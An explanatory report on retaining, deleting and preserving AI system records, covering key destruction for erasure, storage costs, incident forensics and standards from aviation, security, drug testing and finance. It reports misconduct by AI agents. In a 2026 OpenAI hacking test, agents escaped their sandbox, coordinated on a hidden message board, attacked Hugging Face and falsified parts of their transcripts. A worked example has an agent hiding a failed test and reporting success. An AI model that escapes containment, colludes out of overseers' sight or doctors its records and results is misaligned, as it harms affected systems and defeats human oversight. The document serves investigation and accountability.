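In the separate dispute over a sample of conversations, the publishers first wanted 120 million. OpenAI proposed 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, and the publishers accepted that number. On November 7, 2025, Wang rejected OpenAI's later offer to produce only the relevant conversations and ordered the company to hand over the whole de-identified sample.

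OpenAI objected that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. Taken literally, this leaves fewer than 2,000 relevant ones:

```
20,000,000 × 0.0001 = 2,000
```

The publishers answered that the other conversations mattered too. OpenAI's defence is fair use, an American rule that permits some unlicensed copying. That defence depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for and whether it replaces the originals. Wang agreed, and on December 2 refused to reconsider.

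When Stein upheld her orders in January 2026, he rejected OpenAI's argument that the court had to choose the least intrusive way to get the evidence. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secret government wiretaps. Stein found the comparison weak because ChatGPT's users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

The sample ends in November 2024, six months before the preservation order, so the order added nothing to it. OpenAI's ordinary practice of keeping chats until someone deletes them exposed those users. A user who had deleted a 2023 conversation in 2024 should not have been in the sample.

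### Deleting text without breaking the log

Hash chains and Merkle trees make a deletion look like tampering, even if the clinic has only erased a patient's name. The usual solution is to keep the text, or payload, outside the log and put only a commitment to it inside. For record number i, the software computes

```
c_i = H(s_i || p_i)
e_i = Encrypt(k_i, s_i || p_i)
```

Here p_i is the payload, such as a command and its result. The salt s_i is a random value of 32 bytes, and k_i is a random key that the software uses for this record only. H is a hash function, as before. The three results go to different places:

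1. The log stores the commitment c_i, with the time and the type of event. The chain or tree covers these log entries and never touches the payload.
2. Ordinary storage, including backups, holds the encrypted payload e_i.
3. A separate key store holds k_i.

To check record 6 of the repair agent's run, an auditor gets k6, decrypts e6, hashes the result and compares it with c6. To delete record 6, the operator destroys k6. This makes every copy of e6 unreadable, including copies on backup tapes that would be slow to find and rewrite. The log doesn't change, so its hashes still match.

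A record's hash remains after deletion, and without a salt, someone could use it to guess a short text such as a patient's name. Because the salt is inside the encrypted payload, destroying the key also makes the salt unrecoverable, and a random 32-byte value is infeasible to guess. With one 32-byte key per record, the keys for 10,000 runs of 200 records each take up only 64 megabytes.

Most failures of this method come from poor key management. If the software derives each key from one master key, anyone with the master key can recompute k6 after it is deleted. A backup of the key store also makes the deleted key recoverable, so the operator should keep few backups and overwrite them quickly. Destroying a key also doesn't remove copies that an investigator has already decrypted, or the log entry, which may still show that a particular employee opened a patient's file at 14:03.

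Encrypting each record with its own key is usually the right choice, because with a single key for a whole run, the clinic would have to destroy the entire transcript to remove one patient. If a record mentions several patients, the clinic could encrypt each patient's passage separately, or save a redacted copy with a new commitment before destroying the old key.

A dishonest company could also use key destruction to hide evidence. It could destroy the key to record 6, which shows the failing test, and claim that a privacy request required it. The log would prove that the record had existed but not what it contained. Someone outside the team that ran the agent should therefore have to approve every deletion in advance, and the company should add a new log entry with the date, the reason and the people who approved it.

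### Whether regulators accept key destruction as erasure

The GDPR does not define erasure, and data protection authorities have been cautious about what qualifies. The French authority, CNIL, considered commitments, keyed hashes and encryption in its 2018 paper on blockchains. It found that deleting the secret values these methods rely on makes the data practically inaccessible and comes close to the effect of erasure, but it did not say that this is equivalent to erasure.

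The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on blockchains for consultation in April 2025. The draft advises against storing personal data in a ledger that nobody can edit, and states that technical impossibility does not justify ignoring an erasure request. Encrypted data remain personal data under the draft, partly because someone may break the encryption later. A salted hash can be acceptable if the controller deletes both the original data and the salt, and nobody can identify a person from what remains.

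Austria's data protection authority decided in December 2018 that a company could meet an erasure request by anonymising the data, if neither the company nor anyone else could restore the link to the person without disproportionate effort. The UK's Information Commissioner has accepted for some years that an organisation may put data "beyond use" if it can't yet delete them. The organisation must not share the data or use them to make decisions about the person, must protect them, and must commit to deleting them when it can.

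A company that runs its own AI log controls the storage that holds the encrypted payloads, unlike someone who writes to a public blockchain. It should destroy the key at once, then delete the encrypted text when its normal storage cycle allows. The company then relies on key destruction only during the weeks in which old backups survive, which is much easier to defend than leaving encrypted patient data in storage indefinitely.

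### What storage costs, and a schedule based on it

Cost is a poor reason for deleting text. Take an illustrative testing programme of 10,000 runs with 2 million tokens each, on a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 (the number of values each layer passes on for every token):

```
10,000 × 2,000,000 tokens    = 20 billion tokens
20 billion × 4 bytes         = 80 GB of text
80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes         ≈ 1.31 MB of activations per token
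20 billion × 1.31 MB         ≈ 26 million GB, or 26 PB
```

The activations take up about 330,000 times as much space as the text. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing the text would cost $1.60 a month, or less than $200 over ten years. Storing the activations would cost about $520,000 a month.

The text figure assumes that the software stores each message once. An agent usually resends its history to the model with every call. If a run has 200 calls and the average call includes half of the run's text, saving every request in full takes 100 times as much space, or 8 terabytes. That is still affordable, but storing each message once and referring to it by its hash avoids the duplication.

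Nobody needs to store most activations, because someone with the transcript and the weights can run the text through the model again and recompute them. A model of these dimensions has roughly 65 billion weights, by a common rule of thumb:

```
12 × 80 × 8,192² ≈ 64 billion
```

At 2 bytes each, the weights take up about 130 gigabytes. The transcripts and weights together need about 210 gigabytes and can replace 26 petabytes of stored values, which can be recomputed from them. The recomputed values may differ slightly because different chips round differently. For a closed model, only the provider can recompute the values, and only while it keeps that version of the weights.

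These sums and the legal periods suggest a schedule with several tiers. The periods below are proposals, and a company legally required to keep records longer would have to do so.

| Tier | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Not saved by default; 30 days for a few selected runs | Very expensive to keep, and usually possible to recompute |
| Text of ordinary conversations | 30 days | Cheap to keep, but full of personal data |
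| An agent's commands and their results | Six months | Damage can surface late, and the AI Act sets this minimum for high-risk systems |
| Test transcripts, settings and scoring code | Ten years after the model's release | Cheap, with little personal data; lets others check the description that the EU code requires for ten years |
| Weights of each tested version | As long as its test transcripts | Needed to repeat a test or recompute activations |
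| Documentation of serious incidents | Five years after the incident | The EU code's minimum |
| Commitments and deletion entries | As long as the longest-lived record in the same log | Tiny, and needed to check everything else |

The retention limits for the second and third tiers depend on privacy rather than cost. Keeping conversations for thirty days is close to OpenAI's and Anthropic's default for business customers, but it will be too short to catch misuse that emerges slowly. A company could keep flagged conversations longer, as Anthropic does, but it should then publish the limit and measure how many of its flags are false, because each false flag means keeping an innocent person's conversation for up to two years.

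Ten years is a long time to keep transcripts that explain how to carry out an attack. If the evaluator encrypts each run under its own set of keys, it can treat these transcripts differently from the rest. It could keep their keys offline, review every year whether anyone still needs the transcripts, and destroy the keys early if nobody does. The scores, settings and commitments would remain, but nobody could recheck the scoring of those runs, so an independent expert should read a sample of the transcripts before the keys are destroyed.

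## Preserving and examining records after an incident

Some evidence of an incident can disappear within hours, long before any retention period ends. At the clinic with the missing appointments, restarting the agent's own machine can erase its temporary files. The staff will want to restore the appointments at once, but doing that first may overwrite the records that would explain the loss.

### The first hours

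ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard from 2012, advises the people who handle digital evidence first on how to identify, collect, copy and preserve it. It is voluntary guidance on hard disks, phones, cameras and networks, and it predates today's AI agents by about a decade. Its approach still suits the clinic, which could proceed as follows:

1. Stop deletion. The clinic suspends automatic deletion and key destruction for that night's records, and asks the provider and the maker of the appointment software to do the same.
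2. Copy volatile data first, meaning data that will soon disappear, such as the contents of the machine's memory.
3. Hash every copy and send the hashes to someone outside the clinic.
4. Document custody by writing down who handles each copy, when and why.
5. Define the scope: which agents, accounts, systems and dates the investigation covers.
6. Give the investigators access to the copies, and to someone who can explain what they contain.

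Preserving records after an incident can be a legal duty. In US federal courts, a company must keep relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Suspending deletion for this reason is called a legal hold. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as amended in December 2015, a judge can order measures to make up for lost electronic records. If the company destroyed them to keep the other side from using them, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to the company. A hold should name the records it covers and a date for review, because one incident doesn't justify keeping every patient's conversations indefinitely.

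For the second step, RFC 3227, an IETF guide from 2002, recommends copying memory and running processes first, then temporary files, then disks, and then logs on other machines. An agent complicates this because it may still be doing damage while staff make the copies. The clinic should cut off the agent's access to the database and pause its virtual machine rather than shut it down, since staff can copy a paused machine with its memory intact.

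METR (2026) describes its response to a smaller incident, the theft of an API key from a researcher's personal server. It revoked the researcher's access, stopped and copied the server, and copied the researcher's laptop before wiping it. Stopping a server normally erases its memory, so pausing it would have preserved more. But copying the laptop first left evidence to examine, and an outside security consultant later made its own assessment.

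For the fourth step, ISO/IEC 27037 calls for a custody record that identifies each item and shows who had access to it, when, where and for what purpose. The record must also explain any unavoidable change and name the person responsible. The clinic's might look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

| Time | Person | Action | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 6, 08:40 | IT manager | Paused the agent's machine and copied its memory and disk | 9c41 |
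| October 6, 09:15 | IT manager | Copied the tool gateway's log | 77e0 |
| October 6, 11:30 | Outside investigator | Received both copies and recomputed their hashes | 9c41, 77e0 |
| October 7, 10:05 | Outside investigator | Made a working copy of the log and removed patients' names | b2d8 |

The last entry explains why its hash differs from the one for the original log.

The investigators also need the exact model version, system prompt, settings and tools that were in use during the incident. The clinic can save most of these itself, but only the provider can keep the weights of a closed model, so the clinic should ask the provider in writing on the first day not to delete that version.

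### Article 73 of the AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the national authority. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report first.

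The provider must also investigate without delay. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, if the provider of the ranking tool discovers that the tool marks down applicants over fifty, it must inform the authorities before retraining the tool to see whether the bias disappears.

This protection is fairly weak because the article requires notice, not permission. The provider could notify the authority and start retraining the system the same day. The authority should ask the provider to save a complete copy of the old version and experiment only on a second copy, which is much easier with software than with a damaged machine. The rule also doesn't cover the system's logs, so their preservation depends on the Act's six-month minimum and any legal hold.

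The article's original start date, August 2, 2026, has passed, but the article will probably have little effect before December 2027, when the main rules for high-risk systems begin to apply. Article 55 already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to document and report serious incidents, but it does not prohibit them from altering the model.

### What OpenAI saved in July 2026

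In July 2026, agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI got out of their isolated environment through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages and that they also used as a message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack that reached Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents were responsible. Any record it kept for only a few days could have been gone by then.

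Saved files helped OpenAI and Hugging Face discover that they were investigating the same attack. According to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, the agents had stored files in an account at another company. OpenAI's responders preserved those files and found Hugging Face credentials among them. When the responders contacted Hugging Face on July 20, it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and its records contained the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. If the responders had deleted the files, the two companies might have spent longer investigating the attack separately.

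OpenAI made less use of earlier evidence. On June 27, responders traced suspicious network activity to the same hacking test and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after Artifactory failed, OpenAI took it offline, saved its storage and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents started a new message board the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response apparently still did not know about the first one, although the saved storage probably contained much of it.

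After July 20, OpenAI reinstalled the compromised machines and began rebuilding the affected cluster, including its database and storage. In its account of this work, OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone copied the machines first. It has since promised to decide who can pause activity, isolate systems and approve their return to service after an incident. Its examples don't include stopping deletion or saving records, so OpenAI should also give someone the authority to order those.

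### What METR and Redwood received

Outside researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examined the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and August 16. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes two main sets of records, one from the message board and one of transcripts.

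The part of Artifactory that served as the main message board held about 20 million entries. The researchers worked with the 1.2 million whose names began with the two letters that agents used to mark messages. Most were fragments of files, and the rest included about 63,000 separate messages. With an OpenAI researcher, they also examined a random sample of the other 18.8 million entries, selected by an AI model, and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

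The first 285 or so transcripts came from a search for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used. A search like this is more likely to find agents that did what the searcher already suspects. When the researchers drew 100 messages from the board at random, 15 concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to transcripts in the set. OpenAI later traced six. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

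For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It supplied all 1,196 transcripts from the two models' test runs between July 7 and 13 that contained the message board's address. This set partly overlapped with the first, and together they contained about 1,300 transcripts.

The researchers had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared repeatedly on the board, referred to a stage of a project. The broader set of transcripts showed that it was part of the name of an agent that had assigned work to many of the others. Investigators should therefore select transcripts by who took part rather than by suspected wrongdoing, and should get the exact search terms on the first day.

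### Gaps in the records

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the researchers that it couldn't reconstruct those within the available time and computing budget. They estimated them instead, using moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example because it had asked the computer for the date. If entries a and b have known times, the estimate for an entry k between them is

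```
t_k = t_a + (k - a) / (b - a) × (t_b - t_a)
```

Suppose entry 100 was made at 14:00 and entry 140 at 14:20. The formula places entry 110 at 14:05. If entry 105 was a command that ran for 12 minutes, the true time is closer to 14:14.

To check the method, Wijk and colleagues hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to occur close together. In long stretches without known times, estimates could be wrong by hours, enough to reverse the apparent order of two agents' actions. Storing the time with every entry, as the agent log formats discussed earlier do, would have avoided the problem with almost no overhead.

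Parts of many transcripts were also missing. Each agent ran in a container, an isolated workspace that sometimes reset to an earlier state. A reset erased the latest part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it, but not the messages the agent had already posted. One agent noted in its reasoning text that it saw messages of its own that it didn't remember sending. The researchers estimate that resets erased the record of 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity after they found the board. Other transcripts ended too early, in one case apparently hours before the agent's last message.

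The researchers used the surviving messages to measure these gaps. They drew another 100 messages at random and had AI agents search the larger set of transcripts for the action that produced each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more it identified the agent or its script but not the action, and one remained untraced. The researchers concluded from these results and the losses to resets that they had records of a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

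This is a sensible test of completeness, and few investigations of AI systems have anything comparable. But with a sample of 100, the true share of fully traceable messages could plausibly be from 86 to 97 per cent. The sample also came from the board itself, so it couldn't reveal messages that agents had deleted or sent elsewhere. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that ran the board, and OpenAI copied the board on July 20. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the copy significantly, but couldn't rule it out.

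The researchers also estimate that over 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though all the cases they found were small experiments. They relied on OpenAI's statement that it had redacted nothing from the transcripts, and they noticed no sign of redaction. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record what AI systems do as security-critical infrastructure, since AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

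The AI agents that did much of the analysis are another weak point. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. When one of them described a deceptive change that an agent had proposed to Hugging Face's code, it did not make clear that the change was malicious. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers saw no evidence of deliberate lying but doubted that they would have caught it. Running another developer's open-weight model on OpenAI's machines would have provided a second opinion without sending the transcripts anywhere.

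### Who set the terms

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the researchers on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded the agents' use of message boards in training since May, their later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms. The researchers also made some changes in response to its comments on structure, emphasis and tone. Their confidential draft quoted the agents' reasoning text more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others. The published report opens with a statement about redactions like the one in METR's Frontier Risk Report. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access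 to OpenAI's models.

In late July, METR set out what a thorough investigation would require, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI provided only part of what METR said was required.

| METR's requirement | What the researchers had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents |
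| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the causes in training were out of scope |

The lack of access to the internal model had the largest effect. OpenAI had encrypted the model and closed it even to its own researchers. This preserved the weights, but nobody outside the company could test whether the model would do the same thing again or go further under other conditions.

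Critics argued online that the investigation was not independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, could remove text and could decline to invite the researchers back. Some critics thought no other industry would accept such an arrangement as "independent". One called for access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), or a law requiring companies to submit to an investigation after a sufficiently severe incident.

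METR had addressed part of this charge in the report. METR depends on good relations with AI companies and doesn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators. The researchers acknowledged that these concerns had influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their findings. They also praised OpenAI for answering questions and supplying more data when asked.

The critics are right about who controlled the investigation. The outside researchers' report is still useful evidence, because it documents its own gaps in detail and contains much that embarrasses OpenAI. Its main weakness is that the researchers couldn't examine some of the events. OpenAI's own report covers the earlier and later events, but the researchers didn't see it before publication and had no mandate to check it. Forlini found it notably less technical than Hugging Face's account, which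 includes code and evidence from that company's systems. OpenAI's report also omits the instructions the agents received.

### How aviation handles the same problem

Airliners carry two recorders in crash-resistant housings, one for flight data and one for sound in the cockpit. They run whether or not the crew thinks something important is happening. They also overwrite old data, which can do as much harm as a short retention period. When a panel blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 in January 2024, nobody stopped the two-hour voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the event. A US law passed that May requires voice recorders that keep 25 hours of sound.

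Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, contains the rules for accident investigations. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopted the annex in 1951 and has revised it many times. The annex's standards apply to member states unless a state formally notifies ICAO that its own rules differ. The country where an accident happens must protect the evidence and open an investigation. The investigating authority must be independent, and the lead investigator controls the wreckage and the recorders. The investigation's purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame.

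Aviation investigators also depend on the companies involved. The manufacturer's engineers often help interpret the data, just as OpenAI's staff explained their data to METR, but the company doesn't decide which days the investigators may study. The countries of the airline and the manufacturer have 60 days to comment on a draft report. They can't delete a finding, but the investigating state must either amend the report or attach their comments if those countries want it to.

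Annex 13 also limits the use of cockpit recordings. Authorities may release them for purposes other than the investigation only if a designated body decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to that investigation or future ones. In the United States, the NTSB may not publish the audio, and it releases only the parts of the transcript relevant to the accident. These limits make pilots more willing to accept constant recording.

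Much of this could apply to AI:

- A recorder beyond the agent's reach, such as the independent tool gateway described earlier, could run continuously during tests.
- An outside body could take hashed copies on the first day. An evaluator already embedded at the company could do this before a government investigator arrived.
- A provider could attach objections to a report instead of redacting it, except where publication would expose personal data, trade secrets or working attack methods.
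- Investigators could read all the reasoning text and staff messages but publish only the relevant passages. Agents have no privacy to protect, but users and employees do. Published transcripts can also end up in training data and teach later models what investigators look for.

No treaty gives investigators of AI incidents a legal basis for taking custody of a provider's records. The EU's AI Office can demand information, but it also enforces the law, so a company that answers candidly may help build a case against itself. Aviation separates investigation from enforcement, and an AI investigation body would need the same separation.

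It would also need a threshold for opening an investigation. Annex 13 defines an accident in terms of deaths, serious injuries, major damage or a missing aircraft. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder, and many caused no comparable harm. A rule based only on damage would exclude an escape that caused no damage, even though it could reveal the same fault as a later escape that caused harm.

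AI systems also have no required set of recorded values like the one for flight data recorders. A person can listen to two hours of cockpit sound in an afternoon, but a single transcript from the Hugging Face incident could run to millions of tokens. Agents, unlike aircraft, can also try to change the record of their own actions. Investigators of AI incidents do have one advantage over aviation investigators, which is that they can copy the system that failed and run it again as often as they like, if the provider has kept the weights and lets them use them.

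## Existing frameworks that could be adapted

Aviation, IT security, drug testing, finance and car safety have all had to govern sensitive records for decades, and AI companies could borrow from the rules in each field. These rules can be compared on five points: which records they cover, what they require, who checks compliance, what evidence shows that they work, and what would have to change for AI.

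### The ISO/IEC management and security standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how organisations should manage their AI systems through policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and audits. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2023). Its control on event logs requires an organisation to decide in which phases of a system's life it will keep logs, including at least the period when the system is in use. The guidance suggests recording the time of each use, the data the system worked on and any output outside the intended range. The organisation should keep the logs for as long as the system's intended use requires, within its own retention policy.

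A company could satisfy this control with a log that contains none of the repair agent's eight tool calls. *Implementation of 42001*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture slides, similarly criticizes the standard's life-cycle controls in general for leaving many details undefined. The logging control also doesn't mention tampering. Another clause requires companies to protect "documented information" against loss of integrity, but a company could argue that raw event logs aren't documented information.

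According to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), CEN approved the text unchanged as a European standard on March 13, 2026, and national standards bodies had until September to adopt it. This alone doesn't make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

ISO/IEC 27002, a guide to security controls, is much more useful for protecting logs. The current edition, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022), advises that users, including administrators, should not be able to delete or switch off logs of their own activities. It suggests hashing, append-only files and public transparency logs. It also recommends monitoring the clocks of different cloud services and recording how far they differ.

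The advice about administrators needs almost no change for AI, because an agent with administrator rights poses the same risk as a person who has them. But the suggested list of events covers only logins, file access and changes to settings, so a company would have to add prompts, tool calls, model versions and changes to an agent's permissions.

Companies seek certification against the companion standard, ISO/IEC 27001. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison* puts the number of controls in the 2022 edition at 93, down from 114. The 93 controls include logging.

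### What a certificate establishes about a log

Before issuing a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001, an outside auditor examines the company's management system. Certificates normally last three years, with smaller audits in between. Anthropic, for example, obtained one for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025. A certificate is reasonable evidence that a company has policies, has put people in charge of them and checks its own work, but it establishes little about any particular log:

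- The company defines the scope of the management system, which may leave out the product a customer uses.
- Under ISO/IEC 42001, it can exclude the event-log control if it justifies this in its statement of applicability, the document that lists the controls it has chosen.
- It can ignore the guidance on what to log without recording a reason.
- The auditor examines only a sample of the evidence.

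Suppose 1 per cent of a company's 10,000 test runs have missing records, and the auditor goes as far as checking 25 complete runs chosen at random. The chance that all 25 are intact is

```
0.99^25 ≈ 0.78
```

A customer who relies on the logs should therefore ask for the scope, the statement of applicability and the retention policy, then send known events through the system and check whether they appear in the log. Companies can also claim to follow either standard without a certificate, in which case only their own staff may have checked. No public study appears to have compared the AI logs of certified and uncertified companies.

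### The NIST audit controls

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, contains a family of controls for audit records. US federal agencies must apply the catalogue, and other organisations may. A minor release on August 27, 2025, added an item on a standard format for logging security events to a different family.

| Control | Requirement | For the repair agent |
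|---|---|---|
| Events (AU-2) | Choose which events to log and explain why they are adequate for investigating incidents | Justify logging only commands, or only errors |
| Content (AU-3) | Record the type, time, place, source and outcome of each event, and the identities involved | Record 6 shows the failed test, the machine, the agent and the programmer it worked for |
| Protection (AU-9) | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion, and alert someone if these occur | The agent's account can't write to the log |
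| Non-repudiation (AU-10) | Provide "irrefutable evidence" of who performed chosen actions | A signature links each edit to the agent |
| Retention (AU-11) | Keep records for a period the organisation sets | No fixed minimum |

The duty to explain the choice of events resembles the one in draft ISO/IEC 24970. The non-repudiation control suits AI agents well because it covers both an individual and a "process acting on behalf of an individual." Its word "irrefutable" is too strong, however, because a digital signature shows only that someone had the key. Many systems also don't have to meet this control. The U.S. Department of Education's *Audit and Accountability Standards* (2025) apply it only to systems in the highest of three impact levels.

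Some of NIST's best ideas for protecting logs are optional. An organisation can store its logs on a separate machine or on write-once media, and can require two people to approve a deletion. NIST also warns that administrators who are subject to an audit may alter the records or obstruct the logging, and suggests letting only some administrators control logging.

The catalogue leaves many details for organisations to fill in, such as the retention period and the actions that need non-repudiation. A regulator can set these instead, as FedRAMP, the US programme that assesses cloud services for federal agencies, has done in *Audit and Accountability*. Its list of actions that need non-repudiation includes at least adding, changing, deleting, approving, sending and receiving data. An AI regulator could publish similar values for agents, with tool calls and permission changes on the list, without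 writing a new standard.

Formally adopting a control doesn't guarantee good logs. In December 2023, the US Government Accountability Office reported that 20 of 23 federal agencies had missed an August deadline to meet the government's logging requirements. Those requirements came from a separate White House memorandum, but the agencies had been subject to SP 800-53 for years.

The joint AI guidance from the NSA and its partners refers readers to SP 800-53 and recommends an append-only, signed ledger of changes to the data used to train and run AI systems. An evaluator could use the same ledger for test records, although the guidance doesn't discuss this.

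### Good Laboratory Practice and electronic records

In drug testing, as in AI testing, the company that pays for a study usually wants a particular result. Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) governs the laboratory and animal studies that companies submit to regulators as evidence of safety. It grew out of a scandal in the 1970s, when US investigators compared reports by Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large testing company, with the underlying records and found invented data. A jury convicted three former employees of fraud in 1983.

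The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its GLP rule in December 1978, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published an international version in 1981. Both depend on separating the people who do the work from those who check and store the records. In an AI test, the main elements would work as follows:

- **Raw data** are the original records that someone would need to reconstruct the study. For the repair agent, these are the eight records, the settings, the faulty program and the scoring code. The agent's closing message that it has fixed the fault is only a claim about them.
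- **The archivist** is a named person who controls the stored records. After the run, the archivist would take the eight records from the testing team, check their hashes and log everyone who opens them.
- **The quality unit** inspects the study but takes no part in it. One of its members would compare the published score with the raw records, including record 6, and sign a statement with the dates of the inspections.

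An **audit trail** keeps a history of changes to records. The US rule for electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, dates from 1997 and was still in force in August 2026. It requires the computer to record the date and time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record (eCFR, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, 1997). A change must not hide the earlier entry, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record.

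Suppose the evaluator finds a mistake in the repair agent's hidden tests and changes the run's score from fail to pass. Part 11 would require the old score to stay visible and the time of the change to be recorded. GLP would also require the reason for the change and the name of the person who made it. Inspect keeps most of this information, but its author field is only text, so a laboratory would have to link that field to a secure login.

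Inspectors often judge records by five principles known as ALCOA, an acronym an FDA official devised in the 1990s. Record 6 shows how the principles apply to an agent.

| Principle | Record 6 meets it if | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | It identifies the agent, the model version and the person who started the run | Forty agents share one account |
| Legible | People can still read it at the end of the retention period | Only discontinued software can open the file |
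| Contemporaneous | The tool gateway wrote it when the test finished | The agent wrote up all eight steps at the end |
| Original | It contains the test program's own output or an exact copy | It contains only the agent's summary, "nearly all tests pass" |
| Accurate | The output shows what the test program returned | Someone changed "1 failed" to "0 failed" before the gateway recorded it |

Part 11 lets the FDA obtain copies of records and inspect the computer systems that hold them, along with the systems' documentation. Companies must also validate these systems, including their ability to detect invalid or altered records. A ledger that silently skips damaged lines, as Jing's did, would be hard to defend under this requirement.

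### How record checks exposed Able Laboratories

Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, stopped production in May 2005 and recalled everything it had made. FDA inspectors found that its analysts had replaced failing results with passing ones by swapping samples, changing recorded weights and adjusting how the software processed the measurements. The printed results looked acceptable, but the underlying data files contained the failures. Former employees later pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

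This is the same kind of deception as hiding record 6 and reporting only record 8. The electronic records made it possible to prove the deception but didn't prevent it, because the company's quality unit had not reviewed the electronic data or the audit trails. An AI company that appoints a quality unit could fail in the same way. An outsider should therefore compare some published scores with the raw transcripts, choosing the runs without giving the company advance notice.

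The case is good evidence that audit trails help inspectors who read them. It doesn't show how much fraud GLP or Part 11 deters, since nobody can count the falsifications that inspectors miss. Good records also can't make up for a badly designed study. In a 2009 dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, a group of scientists argued that following GLP shows that a laboratory kept proper records, but not that its study could detect harm.

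In guidance on Part 11's scope, the FDA acknowledged concerns that some interpretations of the rule would make compliance far more expensive than expected and discourage new technology without much benefit to public health. In 2003, it announced that it would not normally enforce several requirements, including those on validation and audit trails, although companies still had to follow the underlying rules on records. An AI regulator could avoid some of this trouble by specifying which systems and events need an audit trail before companies start building those systems.

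Adapting the drug rules would require three changes:

1. A law would have to require AI test records in the first place. Part 11 governs only how companies keep records that other FDA rules already demand, and the US state laws on AI demand no test records.
2. The rules would need a place for agents. Part 11 assigns every electronic signature to one person, so each agent would need its own identity and a named person responsible for it.
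3. The rules would have to allow for records on other companies' servers. Part 11 calls a system "open" if the people responsible for its records don't control access to it, and requires extra measures such as encryption. An evaluator who tests a model through a provider's servers is arguably in this position for everything the provider logs.

### SEC Rule 17a-4 and the missing messages

Stockbrokers in the United States must keep far more of their conversations than AI companies must. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers accounts, orders and all communications about the firm's business, including internal ones. Firms must generally keep communications for three years, the first two in an easily accessible place, and some financial records for six. The SEC and the industry's own regulator, FINRA, inspect these records.

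Until 2023, firms that stored these records electronically had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase before the retention period ended. An amendment adopted in October 2022 also lets firms use a system that allows records to be changed or deleted, as long as it keeps a complete audit trail of what happened, when and, where applicable, who did it. The firm must still be able to recreate the original record.

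Either option would preserve record 6. Unalterable storage is simpler to check, because an inspector can test whether the system blocks changes. An audit trail allows corrections, but the inspector also has to test whether it records all of them. Both options are hard to reconcile with the GDPR, because text that someone can recreate has not been erased. An AI rule based on Rule 17a-4 would therefore need an exception for personal data, perhaps with a log entry that remains after the deletion.

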